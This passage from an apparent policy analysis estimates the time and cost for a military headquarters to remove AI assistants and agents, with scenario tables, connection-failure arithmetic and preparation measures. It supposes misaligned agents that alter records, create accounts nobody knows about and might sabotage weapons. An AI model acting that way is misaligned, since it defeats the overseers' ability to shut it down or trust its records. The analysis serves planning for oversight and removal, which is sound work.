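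This works only if the two searches are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a dependent more likely to be on the other. Two teams that read the same network logs will find the same dependents and miss any that don't appear in the logs. If another 100 people paste the AI's summaries into briefings and leave no trace in the logs, the estimate is still 500 when the true total is 600, and the teams will think they have missed 40 dependents when they have missed 140. If one team reads logs and the other interviews staff, their lists may overlap very little and the estimate will be too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low.

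*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs separate counts of what each team found alone and what both found. So the teams should not share results until they finish. More teams help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. If the AI might be misaligned, at least one team would need to work from records the AI could not have changed.

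### Why some connections will fail

The 460 known dependents still need working connections to whatever replaces the AI. If each connection has a 99% chance of working first time, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 460, or about 1%. The headquarters should expect four or five failures. For a 50% chance that every connection works first time, each would need to be about 99.85% reliable.

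Four or five faults might take only a few days to fix if they produced error messages, but a connection that silently drops some vehicles from a map could go unnoticed for months. Moving 46 connections at a time would give each group about a 63% chance of having no faults and make any fault easier to trace, though it would not reduce the total number of faults.

Real failures often share a cause. If 100 connections use the same program to convert dates, an error in that program will break all 100 at once. Shared causes raise the chance of a perfect cutover above 1%, but they could also make an imperfect one much worse.

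The 40 dependents missing from the inventory are a bigger problem than the four or five expected failures, because nobody will have given them a new connection. A better inventory could prevent more trouble than another month of testing the connections staff already know about.

### Three scenarios

The following scenarios are for one large command, and all the ranges are assumptions.

In the easiest scenario, staff use an assistant inside one platform to summarize and draft documents. The assistant has no logins of its own, and several suppliers sell a suitable replacement. GenAI.mil was roughly like this in September 2026. One official told Vincent that staff could not build agents on it or connect it to their inboxes. The number of users is a poor guide to how hard such an assistant would be to remove. DW reported that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil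 in its first five months, but Live in the Future suggests that they each sent as few as 0.4 prompts a day on average.

In the middle scenario, agents have credentials for supply and intelligence systems and wrote some of the software connecting them. The command still trusts the agents and employs people who understand the work.

In the hardest scenario, the same agents are misaligned and the people who used to do their work have gone.

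| Assumed time in months | Assistant | Trusted agents | Misaligned agents, staff gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0.5–1.5 | 2–6 | 4–12 |
| Replacement | 0.5–1 | 3–12 | 6–24 |
| Testing | 1–2 | 2–6 | 3–12 |
| Approval | 1–3 | 3–18 | 3–18 |
| Retraining | 0.5–1 | 1–4 | 3–12 |
| Total restoration time | 3.5–8.5 | 11–46 | 19–78 |
| Verification | 0.5–2 | 2–6 | 6–24 or more |

The figures for replacement, testing and approval are for the slowest function, and other functions would resume sooner. Disconnecting the assistant would take less than a day, and disconnecting trusted agents would probably take days. Disconnecting misaligned agents could take weeks if they had created accounts that nobody knew about.

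The approval times have the best evidence. The upper limit of 18 months is the contractor Joe Saunders's forecast in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The Pentagon has since said it can bring newer companies onto its classified networks in under three months, according to Live in the Future. The replacement times for misaligned agents are long because the command might not trust another AI with some of the work, and would then need to recruit people and get them security clearances.

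Removing Claude took a little over seven months, which is within the range for an assistant. This somewhat supports the assumptions, but Claude was one of the cases used to choose them. Claude had also written software, but the Pentagon could leave that code in place.

Cost depends mainly on how many people work on the removal and for how long. At an assumed $20,000 per person per month, a team of 20 to 50 would cost about $1.4 million to $8.5 million to replace the assistant. For trusted agents, a team of 100 to 300 would cost $22 million to $276 million. For misaligned agents, a team of 200 to 600 would cost $76 million to $936 million. These figures leave out new software, verification after restoration, and whatever the command loses by working more slowly. The team sizes are the weakest assumptions, because no public source gives the cost of removing Claude.

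The actual time and cost could exceed the high figures. If removals follow the same pattern as the projects Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied, about one in nine would cost more than twice the estimate. The low figures would hold only if everything went well, which is unlikely with so many connections.

Approval is the most important unknown for the assistant and for trusted agents. For trusted agents, it accounts for 15 of the 35 months between the low and high estimates, compared with nine for replacement and four for inventory. For misaligned agents with no staff to take over, replacement matters slightly more than approval and accounts for 18 of the 59 months between the estimates.

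However, whether the AI can stay on while it is being replaced affects the capability gap more than any of these factors. A command that trusts its agents could take 46 months to replace them and have almost no gap. If it had to switch off the same agents on the first day, it would lack some functions for at least 11 months.

### Whether the estimates are too long

A war could make approval much faster. Saunders's forecast proved too long for Claude's replacements, so the upper estimate of 18 months may already be out of date. If approval took one month, restoring the work of trusted agents would take 9 to 29 months instead of 11 to 46. But officials who approve a replacement sooner do so with less evidence that it works, as Canada's executives did with Phoenix. The people who would test the replacement are also busy with other work during a war.

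AI tools could make an even bigger difference to replacement and testing. If they cut those two stages by 80%, trusted agents would take about 7 to 32 months to replace. If approval also took only one month, the range would fall to 5 to 15 months, most of it for inventory and retraining. The higher figures for trusted agents are therefore probably too pessimistic for a country with good AI and an urgent reason to act.

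AI could also make the cutover more reliable. If automated testing raised the reliability of each connection from 99% to 99.99%, the chance that all 460 worked the first time would rise from about 1% to about 95%.

These gains would be smaller if the old AI was misaligned. The command could use another supplier's model, but people would have to check more of its work, especially if the two models might share a fault. AI tools would also do little to speed up security clearances for new staff.

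A state might also decide it can do without the AI for a long time. If it believed the AI was preparing to sabotage its weapons, it could switch off every agent that day and accept slower supply and intelligence work for a year. This is a strong objection to treating restoration time as the time needed to get rid of an AI, because a state does not have to keep a dangerous AI running for the 46 months it takes to replace it.

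But a state could accept a larger gap in peacetime than in war. In peacetime, a headquarters could postpone exercises and let reports pile up. During a war, soldiers might die because supplies came late, and an enemy that knew the AI was off might choose that moment to attack. Commanders would probably accept a gap sooner in some functions than in others. For example, they could cut the agents off from weapons and access controls immediately but keep a closely watched assistant to translate documents. That compromise would be much riskier if the assistant and the agents were the same model.

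### What preparation would save

A military can prepare to remove an AI by keeping a spare vendor, writing an exit plan and practising manual operation. Little public evidence shows how much time each step would save, so the savings here are also assumptions.

A spare vendor's model already has authority to operate and can do the main tasks, which in the calculations shortens approval to between two weeks and a month. An exit plan includes an up-to-date list of dependents, a separate login for each agent and labels on the code each agent wrote. For trusted agents, this shortens the inventory to between two weeks and a month, and replacement to 2–6 months. For misaligned agents, it only halves the inventory time, because staff would have to check whether the agents had altered the records.

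Practised manual operation, in which people regularly do the work without the AI, cuts retraining to between two weeks and a month for trusted agents. It helps much more in the hardest scenario because the experienced staff are still there, so replacement falls to 3–12 months and retraining to 1–2 months.

| Preparation | Trusted agents, months to restore | Misaligned agents, months to restore |
|---|---|---|
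| None | 11–46 | 19–78 |
| Spare vendor | 8.5–29 | 16.5–61 |
| Exit plan | 8.5–35 | 17–72 |
| Practised manual operation | 10.5–43 | 14–56 |
| All three | 5.5–15 | 9.5–33 |

The Pentagon has made the most progress on lining up backup vendors, which the June 2026 memorandum also requires. By May it had agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so the eight agreements do not mean eight separate models.

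Manual practice determines how much work gets done while the agents are unavailable, as well as affecting how long restoration takes. Judged by restoration time alone, it looks least useful for trusted agents. If a headquarters goes 20 months without its agents and can do only 10% of their work by hand, it loses the equivalent of 18 months' work. If it can do half, as the satellite ground station's staff could when they started their rehearsed backup, the loss falls to 10 months' work.

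Keeping that ability takes a fair amount of time and money. Two two-week exercises would take up about 8% of the year. If staff did half their usual work during them, the headquarters would lose about 4% of its annual output, before counting the pay of anyone it kept on mainly as a backup. Many managers will also be pushing staff to use AI more. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer submit work unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official reasonably wanted them to learn a new skill, but they would also need time to practise the old one.
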